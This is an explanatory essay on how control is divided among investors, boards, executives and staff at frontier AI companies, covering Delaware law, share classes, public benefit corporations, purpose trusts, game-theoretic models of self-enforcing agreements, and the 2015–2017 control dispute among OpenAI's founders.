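# How power is shared inside frontier AI companies: boards, executives, investors and staff

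## Who holds power in an AI company: shareholders, boards, executives and staff

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four parties share control of such a company. Investors supply the money and usually hold the shares. A board of directors oversees the business, executives under a chief executive run it from day to day, and staff build and operate the models. How they divide control determines who can start a training run, approve a release or halt either one.

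Company law and the documents each company writes for itself set out part of this division of power. They grant formal power, which is the right to decide. Real power is the ability to make a decision take effect, and someone else often holds it. For example, a board may have every right to dismiss a chief executive even when most of the staff would leave with that person.

### The ordinary chain of control

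Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets most of the rules. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it require an annual meeting at which shareholders elect the directors. Each share has one vote unless the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that fixes a company's share classes and voting rights, provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. If the company holds no election within 30 days after the appointed date, or for 13 months if it has set no date, any shareholder or director may ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one.

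Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the elected directors manage the company or direct those who do, except where the certificate of incorporation gives that task to someone else. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting, and three of them can bind the company. The board may also delegate most of its powers to a committee of as few as one director, but no committee may change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve a transaction that the law reserves for shareholders.

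The board normally chooses the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. The chief executive hires everyone else, directly or through managers.

Holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove a director with or without cause, but there are two exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders usually need cause. If one class of shares elects a director, only holders of that class can remove that director without cause. Shareholders have no right to give the chief executive orders. If they dislike a decision, they can replace the directors or sue them, though such suits are hard to win. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, but according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, courts defer to the business judgment of directors who have met those duties.

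In a typical young technology company, investors hold much of the power, both as shareholders and on the board. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms usually insist on board seats and buy preferred shares, which often carry vetoes over major decisions, and that as a group they frequently hold most of the votes. Several AI companies have tried to separate control from funding, mainly by using different classes of shares.

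### How share classes separate votes from money

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder holds five, with ten votes each, and investors hold the other 95, with one vote each. The founder then has 50 votes out of 145, or about 34%, in return for 5% of the shares. More generally, a holder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each with *v* votes, against one-vote shares for everyone else, has this portion of the total:

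*vs* / (*vs* + 1 − *s*)

If a shareholder's shares carry *v* votes each and all other shares carry one, the shareholder has a majority of the votes once their fraction of the company, *s*, exceeds 1 / (*v* + 1). With ten-vote shares, that is slightly more than 9% of the company.

Even 34% can amount to control if the remaining shares are scattered and the holder also runs the business. The Delaware Code allows for this in its rules on conflicts of interest. A person without a majority can still count as a controlling stockholder if he or she has at least a third of the votes and managerial authority over the company, and if the two together give the same power as a majority would. A founder who is chief executive might meet that test with 34%, while a passive investor with an identical stake would not. The classification has consequences. Shareholders can challenge a deal between the company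 and its controller unless disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approved it under set procedures, or the terms were fair. (A deal that cashes out the other shareholders needs both approvals, or fair terms.)

Extra votes are the mildest version of the technique. A certificate of incorporation may instead give one class of shares the right to elect a fixed number of directors, whatever those shares are worth, and it may give particular directors more than one vote each at board meetings. Shareholders may also let someone else vote their shares, either by granting a proxy or by depositing the shares in a voting trust, where a trustee votes them. Knowing who owns an AI company, and in what proportions, is therefore not enough to tell who picks its board.

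The New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE, treats a listed company as a controlled company when an individual, a group or another company has more than 50% of the votes for directors, and Nasdaq (2009) used the same threshold. A controlled company on the NYSE need not have a majority of independent directors or follow the exchange's rules on nominating and compensation committees. It must still keep an audit committee and disclose which exemptions it uses. The founder with 34% of the votes falls short of the threshold. If the same founder doubled the stake to ten ten-vote shares out of 100, he or she would have about 53% of the votes, and the company could use these exemptions.

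### Legal forms with a purpose, and who may sue

A controlled company is otherwise an ordinary company and needs no purpose beyond its business. If its directors or controller breach their duties, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Delaware sets no minimum holding for such a suit in an ordinary company, as the Open Casebook notes, so the owner of a single share may try to bring one. In *Schoon v. Smith*, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to give directors the same right, reasoning that shareholders could already sue over any breach of fiduciary duty.

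Some AI companies have adopted legal forms that add a public mission. In each case, the mission's practical effect depends on who can go to court if the people in charge ignore it.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company materially affects, and the stated purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% of the shares and $2 million worth. In a PBC worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion in shares if the company were unlisted, but only $2 million if it were listed.

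Even if a group clears the threshold, directors can easily meet the legal standard. They satisfy their duty if a decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. They have no enforceable duty to the public or to the people their products affect. The company must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but it need not publish the report unless its own documents require that. The form gives directors freedom to put the mission ahead of profit, but relatively little reason to fear legal action if they do not.

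A **nonprofit parent** controls a for-profit company, usually by holding the right to appoint its directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does for OpenAI's operating company. Ultimate control therefore rests with the nonprofit's board, which has no shareholders to elect it. In many nonprofits, the serving directors choose their successors.

A charity has no owners, so the state's attorney general oversees it in their place. Every state attorney general has a role in overseeing charitable trusts and those who run them, as Brody explains in the *Indiana Law Journal*, and the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) recently restated the Delaware attorney general's long-standing responsibility to protect the beneficiaries of charities. In California, section 5142 of the Corporations Code also lets the charity itself, its officers, its directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the charitable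 assets, and any private person authorised by the attorney general sue over a breach of charitable trust. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, applied that rule to a director's suit. The rule gives a dissenting director of a California charity a route to court that a dissenting director of a Delaware company lacks.

Members of the public cannot act themselves unless the attorney general authorises them. The attorney general could act on their behalf, but supervises well over 100,000 organisations (California Attorney General, 2022).

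In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue. Under the Delaware statute, as the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* amended it in August 2025, that person is an "enforcer" named in the trust document or, failing that, appointed by the Court of Chancery. Anyone with a greater interest in the purpose than the general public has may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the document rules this out. The document may also give one person the exclusive right to sue. The Delaware Code (2025) also lets the trust's creator enforce it or designate others to do so.

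The drafters of a purpose trust can choose who may enforce it. The leading example in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects Anthropic directors. Its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its shareholders can enforce the trust. Even when a trust's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, most people have no legal standing to enforce it.

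### Where real power comes from

Lawsuits are slow, and under all these legal forms few people can bring one. Between lawsuits, a division of power lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party expects to lose more than it gains by breaching it. The losses each party can impose on the others depend on resources that no certificate of incorporation provides.

Information is the most basic of them. Directors typically meet at intervals and learn about the company mostly from the executives they supervise. Delaware law fully protects directors from liability when they rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, but this protection doesn't ensure that the reports are complete. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had hindered their work. The designers of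 Anthropic's Trust evidently saw the same danger, since Morley and colleagues describe a separate agreement that lets trustees request information, though the company may refuse on some grounds.

A board may lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a safety test was a good one, even if it ordered the test and received the full results. The people best able to judge are often those who built the model or whose work depends on releasing it. Directors can hire outside experts, but executives and staff usually control the access those experts need.

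Physical control of a model is also a source of power. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. If a board resolves to stop a training run, the run continues until someone with system access stops it. If the board resolves to withdraw a model, it cannot recall copies that have left the company. The computers may belong to another firm. Training and running large models takes so much processing power that, as Fan and Nguyen recount, AI start-ups have raised billions from large technology companies. A partner that supplies the money and the data centres has influence even without a vote or a board seat.

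Investors without a majority also gain leverage when the company needs more cash, because new backers can set conditions. Fan and Nguyen describe how, when a start-up has grown less than it planned and must raise money on worse terms, the new investors may convert the earlier investors' preferred shares to common stock, shrink those investors' holdings and install their own board. A company that often has to raise money is renegotiating its control arrangements almost continuously, while one with large profits can keep the arrangements it has.

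Personal loyalty and the ability to leave are most effective together. One engineer resigning in protest does a large company little harm, but several hundred resigning together can take away most of what the investors paid for, because so much of the value lies in their expertise. The threat is credible only if they have somewhere to go with comparable pay and computing power. OpenAI's staff had such a place in 2023. Within days of Altman's dismissal, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised them all jobs, and the board took him back. We cannot infer from this one case, which involved an unusually willing rival employer, how often staff would prevail elsewhere. Formal power also still mattered, since Altman returned as chief executive but, at first, without a seat on the board.

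Staff have very little formal power to counter this. Delaware's rules give employees no part in choosing directors or executives unless they own voting shares. Federal rules require a listed company's audit committee to keep a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting and auditing, but not about product safety.

| Party | Formal rights | Practical leverage |
|---|---|---|
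| Shareholders, including a nonprofit parent or trust with voting shares | Elect and remove directors; approve some major transactions; sue on the company's behalf, with a minimum stake to enforce a PBC's balancing duty | Supplying or refusing the next round of money; for some investors, supplying the computing power as well |
| Board of directors | Manage the company or oversee those who do; appoint and dismiss the chief executive; delegate powers to committees | Depends on independent information, and on whether executives and staff will accept a replacement chief executive |
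| Executives | Whatever authority the bylaws and the board give them | Control over what the board learns; the loyalty of staff; ties to investors and suppliers; the option of joining or founding a rival |
| Staff | No vote as employees; votes only through any voting shares they own | Technical knowledge; hands-on access to weights and training runs; the threat to leave together |

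## What makes an agreement hold when no outside authority enforces it

The founders of an AI company may promise early staff and donors that a safety committee can hold back any model it considers dangerous. Years later, if a rival is about to release a similar model, keeping that promise could cost billions of dollars. A court will sometimes make the founders keep it. Otherwise, the promise holds only if it is self-enforcing, and economists and political scientists have worked out some of the conditions that make it so.

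### Why courts leave gaps

A contract can settle only what its drafters could foresee and describe. Nobody writing the safety committee's rules five years in advance could have listed the tests that a later model ought to pass. Drafters therefore usually specify who will decide but not what they should decide. In Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the parties cannot describe future projects, so their contract only allocates the right to choose among them. The safety committee's rules might similarly let it block a release until testing is "adequate". If the executives and the committee later disagree about what "adequate" means, a judge has very little text to apply.

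Judges are also reluctant to replace directors' business judgment with their own, partly because they are not experts in the business and see each decision with hindsight. A plaintiff is therefore more likely to succeed by showing that directors had a conflict of interest or never informed themselves than by showing that they chose badly. Directors who read the safety report, debated it and released the model anyway would have a strong defense.

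A contested lawsuit can take years to get through preliminary motions, the exchange of documents, trial and appeal. A judge can order the company to hold off on the disputed action in the meantime, but the plaintiff normally has to show a good chance of winning and a harm that money could not repair. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a final judgment may concern a model that hardly anyone still uses.

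Someone harmed by a broken agreement may have no right to sue. Members of the public and outvoted directors of a Delaware corporation usually don't. An employment contract may also include none of the founders' public statements that led an employee to take the job.

### Formal authority without information

Even without a court, the committee has its formal right to say no. But that right may give it little control if it lacks information, as Aghion and Tirole's model shows. In the model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes projects. One of their examples is a board and its management.

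Both sides investigate the possible projects. The board learns what it needs to know with probability *E*, and management does so with probability *e*. An informed board chooses the project it likes best. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse. If neither side is informed, nothing goes ahead. Let *B* be the board's profit from its own favourite project, and α the fraction of that profit it can expect from management's favourite. Before the cost of its own investigations, the board can expect:

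*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

With illustrative values of *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, the board makes its own choice 20% of the time. Management's proposal goes through 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to act. Management therefore has real authority over most decisions, even though the board keeps formal authority over all of them.

Several common conditions shift real authority further towards management. A board with too many matters to supervise investigates each one less. When a product will soon become obsolete, a long investigation is harder to justify because of the delay, so the board is more likely to approve the proposal unexamined. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who become involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Spreading the benefits of oversight among several overseers can also weaken it,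 since each has less reason to do the work.

Management also chooses what to tell the board. Suppose it has early information that would make the board's investigation easier. If the board then picks the project itself, management expects a fraction β of the benefit it would get from its own favourite project. In the model, management shares the information only if β is greater than *e*, its own chance of finding a project to propose. If *e* is 0.9, management shares the information when it expects to keep 95% of its benefit, but not when it expects to keep 30%. The board therefore learns least when its interests differ most from management's, which is when it most needs the information.

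Closer supervision also has a drawback, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. A board might reasonably intervene only in important matters. But in the model, an informed board can enforce its decisions. If executives can ignore or replace the board, whether its decisions hold depends on what the executives would lose by doing so.

### The basic condition

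Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) gives a general rule for agreements that no outsider enforces. Each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing (what future gains are worth today, discounted for the wait). The agreement therefore depends on the parties expecting valuable future dealings with each other. If they all know which round will be the last, nothing deters a breach in that round. Expecting that breach gives them less reason to comply in the round before, and the agreement can unravel back to the start.

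In a group that shares control of a company, a breach may go unnoticed, or the others may notice and do nothing. We can add both possibilities to the rule. Suppose a leader would gain *G* by breaking the bargain. The others detect the breach with probability *d*. If they detect it, they act together with probability *c*, and if they act, the leader loses *L*, measured at its present value and in the same units as *G*. The leader's expected loss is the product of the last three quantities, so a leader who cares only about these gains and losses keeps the bargain when:

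*G* < *d* × *c* × *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* = 10, *L* = 40, *d* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 16, which is more than *G*, so the bargain holds. If the others become less likely to act together and *c* falls to 0.2, the expected loss drops to 6.4 and the bargain fails. With the other values unchanged, the bargain holds only if *c* is above about 0.31.

Better monitoring alone would not make the second bargain hold. Even if the others were certain to detect a breach, the expected loss would be 8, still less than the gain. Because the three factors multiply, a very low value for one can offset high values for the other two.

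The formula assumes that a punished leader still keeps the gain. If the others can also reverse the breach, the leader loses *G* as well, and the total at risk rises from 40 to 50. The bargain then holds with any *c* above 0.2. Shareholders can reappoint a director whom the executives forced out, but nobody can reliably recall a model's weights after their release, so promises about releasing weights need stronger deterrence.

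A bargain can also fail without any change in the safeguards. In the first example, the leader keeps the bargain while *G*, the gain from breaking it, is below 16. If commercial success raises *G* to 20 and the penalty stays the same, the leader breaks the bargain, even though the others are as watchful and united as before.

### Why a leader would agree to be removable

Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader may help to create a body with the power to punish him because he needs support. In his model, a leader needs captains to fight for him when a rival appears, and they will do so only if they expect to be paid afterwards. Once he has won, he can do without them until the next challenge, so he is tempted to keep the money. If nobody can punish him for that, his promise to pay isn't believable, and few people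 will fight for him.

Myerson compares several regimes. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, only that captain withdraws support. In a "weak court", the captains meet and hear one another's grievances, so if the ruler cheats one, he loses the support of all, but the loss matters only when the next challenger arrives. In a "strong court", the captains' loss of confidence immediately triggers a challenge, and the ruler falls.

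In the numerical example, power yields an income of 90 per period, a challenger appears once every five periods on average, and each rival has 30 captains. A ruler who also wants 30 captains must promise each of them 2.5 per period, or 75 in total, which leaves him 15. Allowing for the chance of defeat and for discounting, keeping the promise is worth 100 to him over time. Paying nobody and keeping the full 90 until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. A weak court cannot deter him from cheating, and the captains can foresee this, so they never join. With a strong court, he would lose office immediately if he cheated and would gain nothing, so the captains believe his promise and all 30 join.

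The example shows how much the timing of a penalty matters. A board that can dismiss the chief executive immediately resembles a strong court. Investors who can only refuse to join the next funding round are closer to a weak one, because the chief executive benefits from a breach until the company runs low on cash. The later that happens, the smaller the present value of the investors' *L*.

Myerson's reasoning also suggests that founders will accept limits on themselves early, when they have the most to gain from doing so because they need scarce researchers and other people's money. After the company succeeds, they need each supporter less, so something other than their wish to recruit must keep the limits in place.

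A court strong enough to remove the leader could also demand more than he promised. According to Myerson, its demands depend on the members' shared expectations about what the leader owes them. If they insist on equal shares, each new member becomes more expensive and the group stays smaller. In the same example, regimes run by equals settle at 18 supporters each, compared with 30 for regimes with a single leader and a strong court.

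### How meetings raise the chance of detection

Captains who never meet may not know that the ruler has cheated one of them. If they all gather regularly at court, any captain can complain, and if one is unexpectedly absent, the others can tell that something is wrong. In Myerson's model, captains have no reason to complain falsely, because a captain the ruler is paying would lose that income if the court turned against the ruler.

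*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009), a working paper on dictators and their allies, describes a subtler kind of cheating. The ruler promises his allies a share of the benefits of governing, but in some periods there is a crisis and nothing to share. Because he knows more about the state's finances than they do, he can keep their share and falsely claim there was a crisis. An executive could similarly choose to cut a safety team's allocation of computing power and blame a shortage.

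Councils and committees with settled rules make it harder for a ruler to hide their actions from members, because members regularly see the same information. Members may not be able to tell whether a report is complete, but they can easily see that the ruler cancelled a meeting or made a decision without the required vote. For a company, the equivalents might be a fixed calendar of board meetings, a duty to show directors the test results before each release, and access for outside evaluators whom the executives did not choose.

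Meetings also protect a leader who keeps his word. Boix and Svolik point out that when allies know little, they may suspect a breach that never happened. Let *f* be the chance that they wrongly believe an honest leader has cheated. Honesty then carries an expected loss as well, and the condition becomes:

*G* < (*d* − *f*) × *c* × *L*

With the original numbers and an *f* of 0.3, the right-hand side falls from 16 to 10, which equals the gain from breach, so the leader no longer has a reason to prefer honesty. Good monitoring has to separate real breaches from false alarms, because a board that treats every rumour as proof gives executives less reason to behave well.

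Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. Boix and Svolik find some evidence that leaders who govern through these institutions stay in power longer and survive economic downturns better. The comparison cannot fully rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers who already feel secure are more willing to tolerate a legislature.

### Why acting together is difficult

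Detecting a breach doesn't help if everyone who notices it waits for somebody else to respond. A director who objects alone may lose the seat, and an engineer who resigns alone gives up a salary and changes nothing. Each might act if enough others did, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Both "everyone acts" and "nobody acts" can be stable, because in either case nobody gains by being the exception.

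Boix and Svolik model the choice a ruler's ally faces when a challenger appears. A loyal ally receives his agreed benefit *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. An ally who joins the challenger gets what the challenger offers, minus a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction *q* of the allies join. When everyone knows the exact value of the offer and it lies between zero and *b* + *r*, the outcome depends entirely on what the allies expect one another to do.

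In practice allies talk in secret, and each has a slightly different idea of what the challenger's offer is worth. This small uncertainty removes the double outcome. An ally who is exactly undecided has no reason to think that any particular turnout is likelier than another, so he puts the chance of failure at *q*. Staying loyal is then worth *qb* to him, and rebelling is worth the offer minus *qr*. It follows that allies rebel when the offer exceeds:

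*q*(*b* + *r*)

Suppose *b* is 10, *r* is 20 and a rebellion needs 60% of the allies. While the ruler keeps his promise, they will rebel only for an offer worth more than 18. If he stops paying them, *b* drops to zero and an offer above 12 is enough. A challenger offering 15 would therefore bring down a ruler who had cheated his allies but not one who had kept his promise, which is what deterrence requires. If the ruler can raise the punishment, *r*, to 30, the offer needed after a breach rises back to 18, and he can cheat safely.

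Myerson puts more weight on shared beliefs. People support a leader when they expect others to, so custom, precedent or a public signal can change whether a leader has their support. Boix and Svolik accept that this is possible but doubt that it matters much when the stakes are so high. They think the balance of power and the benefits on offer matter more. They tested this on the survival of legislatures, using countries' dependence on a few exports and the end of the Cold War as indirect measures of shifts in power between rulers and allies. The effects ran in the directions they had predicted, but both measures are rough. The end of the Cold War, for example, changed much else.

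The two views are partly compatible. Resources and outside offers determine whether a joint response is feasible, and expectations can affect whether people attempt it. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could see from the signatures on their letter how many others were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving financially feasible.

If power matters more than procedure, written rules will constrain a leader only when they also give other people something to bargain with. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions bind a dictator when they give other elites access to the state and so create potential challengers. A later version of the paper explains that elites in high office gain resources and prestige, build their own followings and eventually become able to replace the leader. On this reasoning, a safety committee with its own budget, staff and access to the models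 is a stronger check than one with the same formal powers but none of these resources.

Formal rules alone have a poor record in dictatorships. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report an earlier count by Svolik in which about two-thirds of leadership changes between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved overt violence. The count covers only changes of leader, so it leaves out cases where the rules restrained a leader who stayed in office.

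Leaders can also gradually weaken those who share power with them. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a dictator who uses his position to acquire power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested while the allies can still remove the ruler, and established once the ruler has so much power that their threat is no longer credible. Boix and Svolik (2013), in the published version of their paper, similarly conclude that institutions become ineffective or break down once the imbalance of power grows too large.

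A chief executive might do the same by replacing one director, moving one team or narrowing one committee's access to information. Each step may not seem worth a confrontation on its own, but it can make the other parties less likely to notice or resist the next one.

### Threats that cost too much to carry out

The people who would punish a breach also have something to lose. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive may destroy much of the company's value, including what the board hoped to achieve through it. An investor who withdraws computing power may ruin its own investment. If punishing a breach would hurt these people more than tolerating it, a leader who knows this can expect them to give way, however large *L* is.

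For this reason, a harsher penalty can deter less than a milder one. Suppose the only possible response would cause the leader a loss of 100, but would harm everyone else so much that there is just a 5% chance they would use it. With *d* at 0.8, the leader's expected loss is 4, too little to deter a breach worth 10. A milder response that causes the leader a loss of 25, and that the others would use 70% of the time, gives an expected loss of 14, which is enough. Boix and Svolik make a related point about dictatorships, where the allies' only punishment is rebellion, a crude one. A company's founders can provide for smaller steps, such as delaying one release, withholding part of an executive's pay or requiring a second vote.

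An agreement can also give the power to punish to people who would lose little by using it. Trustees who own no shares, for example, may be more willing to act because they don't lose money when a delayed release lowers the share price. But they may also know less about the business and have fewer allies among the staff, which can make them less likely to detect a breach or punish it successfully.

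### How far a company resembles a dictatorship

The political models apply to companies because executives, like rulers, depend on other people. Rulers have limited physical capacity to carry out their own decisions, so they must rely on administrators, including the police and army (Dragu and Polborn 2013). Executives similarly rely on engineers, though less so if AI systems can take over the engineers' work. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

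Leaving a company is much less risky than rebelling against a dictator, because an engineer who resigns does not risk prison, and rival AI companies pay well. If the punishment *r* in the earlier example is cut from 20 to 5, allies desert for an offer of 9 instead of 18, even when the leader has kept every promise. Easy exit strengthens the staff's threat to leave, but it also exposes an honest leader to a rival with a large recruiting budget. People also often leave one at a time. If the employees most critical of the leader go first, those who remain may be less inclined to resist, which makes the next breach easier. Leaving costs employees more if they forfeit shares when they go.

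Boix and Svolik assume that no independent authority stands above the ruler and his allies. Companies are subject to courts, but courts can enforce some promises better than others. A judge can readily decide whether a vote reached the required majority or who validly sits on the board, and a chief executive who ignored the ruling would face penalties that a dictator would not. It is much harder for a judge to decide whether a safety test was thorough enough. Founders can therefore make a vague promise easier to enforce by turning it into a precise right, for instance by requiring the committee's signed consent before any release. Staff and directors must still find out whether the executives respected that right, and someone with standing must be willing to sue.

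Investors can sell their shares, whereas Myerson's captains have no market for their claims on the ruler. An investor who dislikes a decision may find it easier to sell than to organise a revolt, which lowers *c*. The buyer may not know what the founders originally promised, or may have bought the shares to change those promises. In an unlisted company, restrictions on transfers can keep investors in place longer and give them more reason to object. A sale can also strengthen discipline if it gives one holder enough votes to replace the board.

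The "ruler" is harder to identify in a company. In a founder-controlled company, the founder fits the role. Elsewhere, the board has the formal right to dismiss the chief executive, but the chief executive may have the staff's loyalty, and either could break a bargain with the other. We have to work out the condition separately for each party, because a *G* or *L* that restrains the chief executive may not restrain the directors.

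The basic condition also assumes that people either detect a breach or miss it, but in real disputes they often disagree about whether one has happened. If an executive sincerely thinks a test was adequate and a director sincerely thinks it was not, the director will find it harder to rally the others than if someone had plainly lied. Conscience, friendship and professional pride may also lead people to keep promises that the condition predicts they will break, or to resign when resigning gains them nothing. Nobody can measure *d* or *c* precisely before a crisis, so the condition is more useful for finding weaknesses in an arrangement than for predicting its failure.

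A self-enforcing agreement protects only those who can punish a breach. Myerson says the contract in his model is between a leader and his active supporters, not the leader and the population. The same limit applies to an AI company's promises to the public. If executives, directors, investors and staff would all profit from releasing a model early, none of them has a financial reason to enforce a promise to wait, even if they all know of the breach and could easily act together.

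## OpenAI's founders and the dispute over control, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began with a promise to benefit humanity that few people outside the organisation could enforce. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), asked Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the researchers were paid as if they worked at a start-up.

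Messages from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and their co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever became public through a lawsuit that Musk later brought and through OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The record is incomplete because the parties had reasons to publish some messages and not others, and discussed much by phone.

### The 2015 nonprofit

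In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it when the right course was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and thought the head of the research team should probably not be on the panel. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

By November 2015 Altman was planning a Delaware nonprofit with a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. He also wanted a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, partly because paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus YC stock made their incentives less clear. But he went ahead, and OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December.

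Musk urged the others to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and said he would cover whatever other donors did not. The actual donations were much smaller. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and others gave more than $90 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million.

### The 2017 talks

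By mid-2017 the founders wanted far more computing power than they expected donations to buy. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. After a meeting in July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The founders then had to decide who would own and run a for-profit company.

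Shivon Zilis, a go-between, summarised Brockman and Sutskever's position for Musk in late August. They could accept him having nearly full control at first if he gave the company enough of his time. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread more widely after two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying" and said they should start a company themselves.

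The talks continued. In messages from early September, Brockman and Zilis discussed Musk's apparent insistence on 50–60% of the equity. On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he, as the main investor, could appoint four directors and common shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. According to OpenAI (2024), he also said he needed to be chief executive, and he had a public benefit corporation registered on 15 September as the proposed new company.

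Musk's voting rules made the promised dilution of his control uncertain. Adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a candidate. If Musk's four appointees followed his wishes, they could keep the board at seven and preserve his 4–3 majority indefinitely. Removing a director would require the same level of agreement, so the other three could not vote his appointees out. Musk described the terms as only approximately right, and lawyers might have fixed this problem.

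On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they should have raised their concerns sooner. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that control, but he had also said that he needed to be chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared that he would keep control as the company neared AGI, even if he did not intend to at the time.

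Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Musk therefore had the same credibility problem with them that Myerson's ruler has with his captains.

Brockman and Sutskever also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the episode as a power struggle that ended with Altman in the post Musk had wanted.

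Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said the two could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### What Musk was promised

Two days after the talks collapsed, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else. She then reported that Altman was also happy to keep the nonprofit. These emails are the closest the *OpenAI Email Archives* come to a promise about OpenAI's structure after the 2017 talks. But Zilis was relaying what the others wanted at the time. She didn't say how long OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and the guarantee she mentioned was about Brockman and Sutskever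 staying.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk then sought a firmer commitment, asking for two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to solicit staff. It says they considered these terms but never accepted them.

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017 and cited them as evidence that Musk's co-founders had secretly planned a for-profit company. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why they should not make that promise, and that they never did.

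The notes partly support each side. Brockman was avoiding an explicit commitment, which helps OpenAI, but he also expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him.

In 2017, Musk was less committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit than his lawyers suggested. Their filing quoted him as wanting it to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in the fuller call notes that OpenAI published, he asked how to turn the nonprofit into a company that fitted this description, while keeping the nonprofit "in some form".

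### Musk's departure and the capped-profit company

Money was Musk's main source of leverage. Brockman's notes record Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. But OpenAI said in March 2024 that when Musk withheld funding during the 2017 talks, the investor Reid Hoffman covered the gap. With another backer available, Musk could do less damage by stopping his payments.

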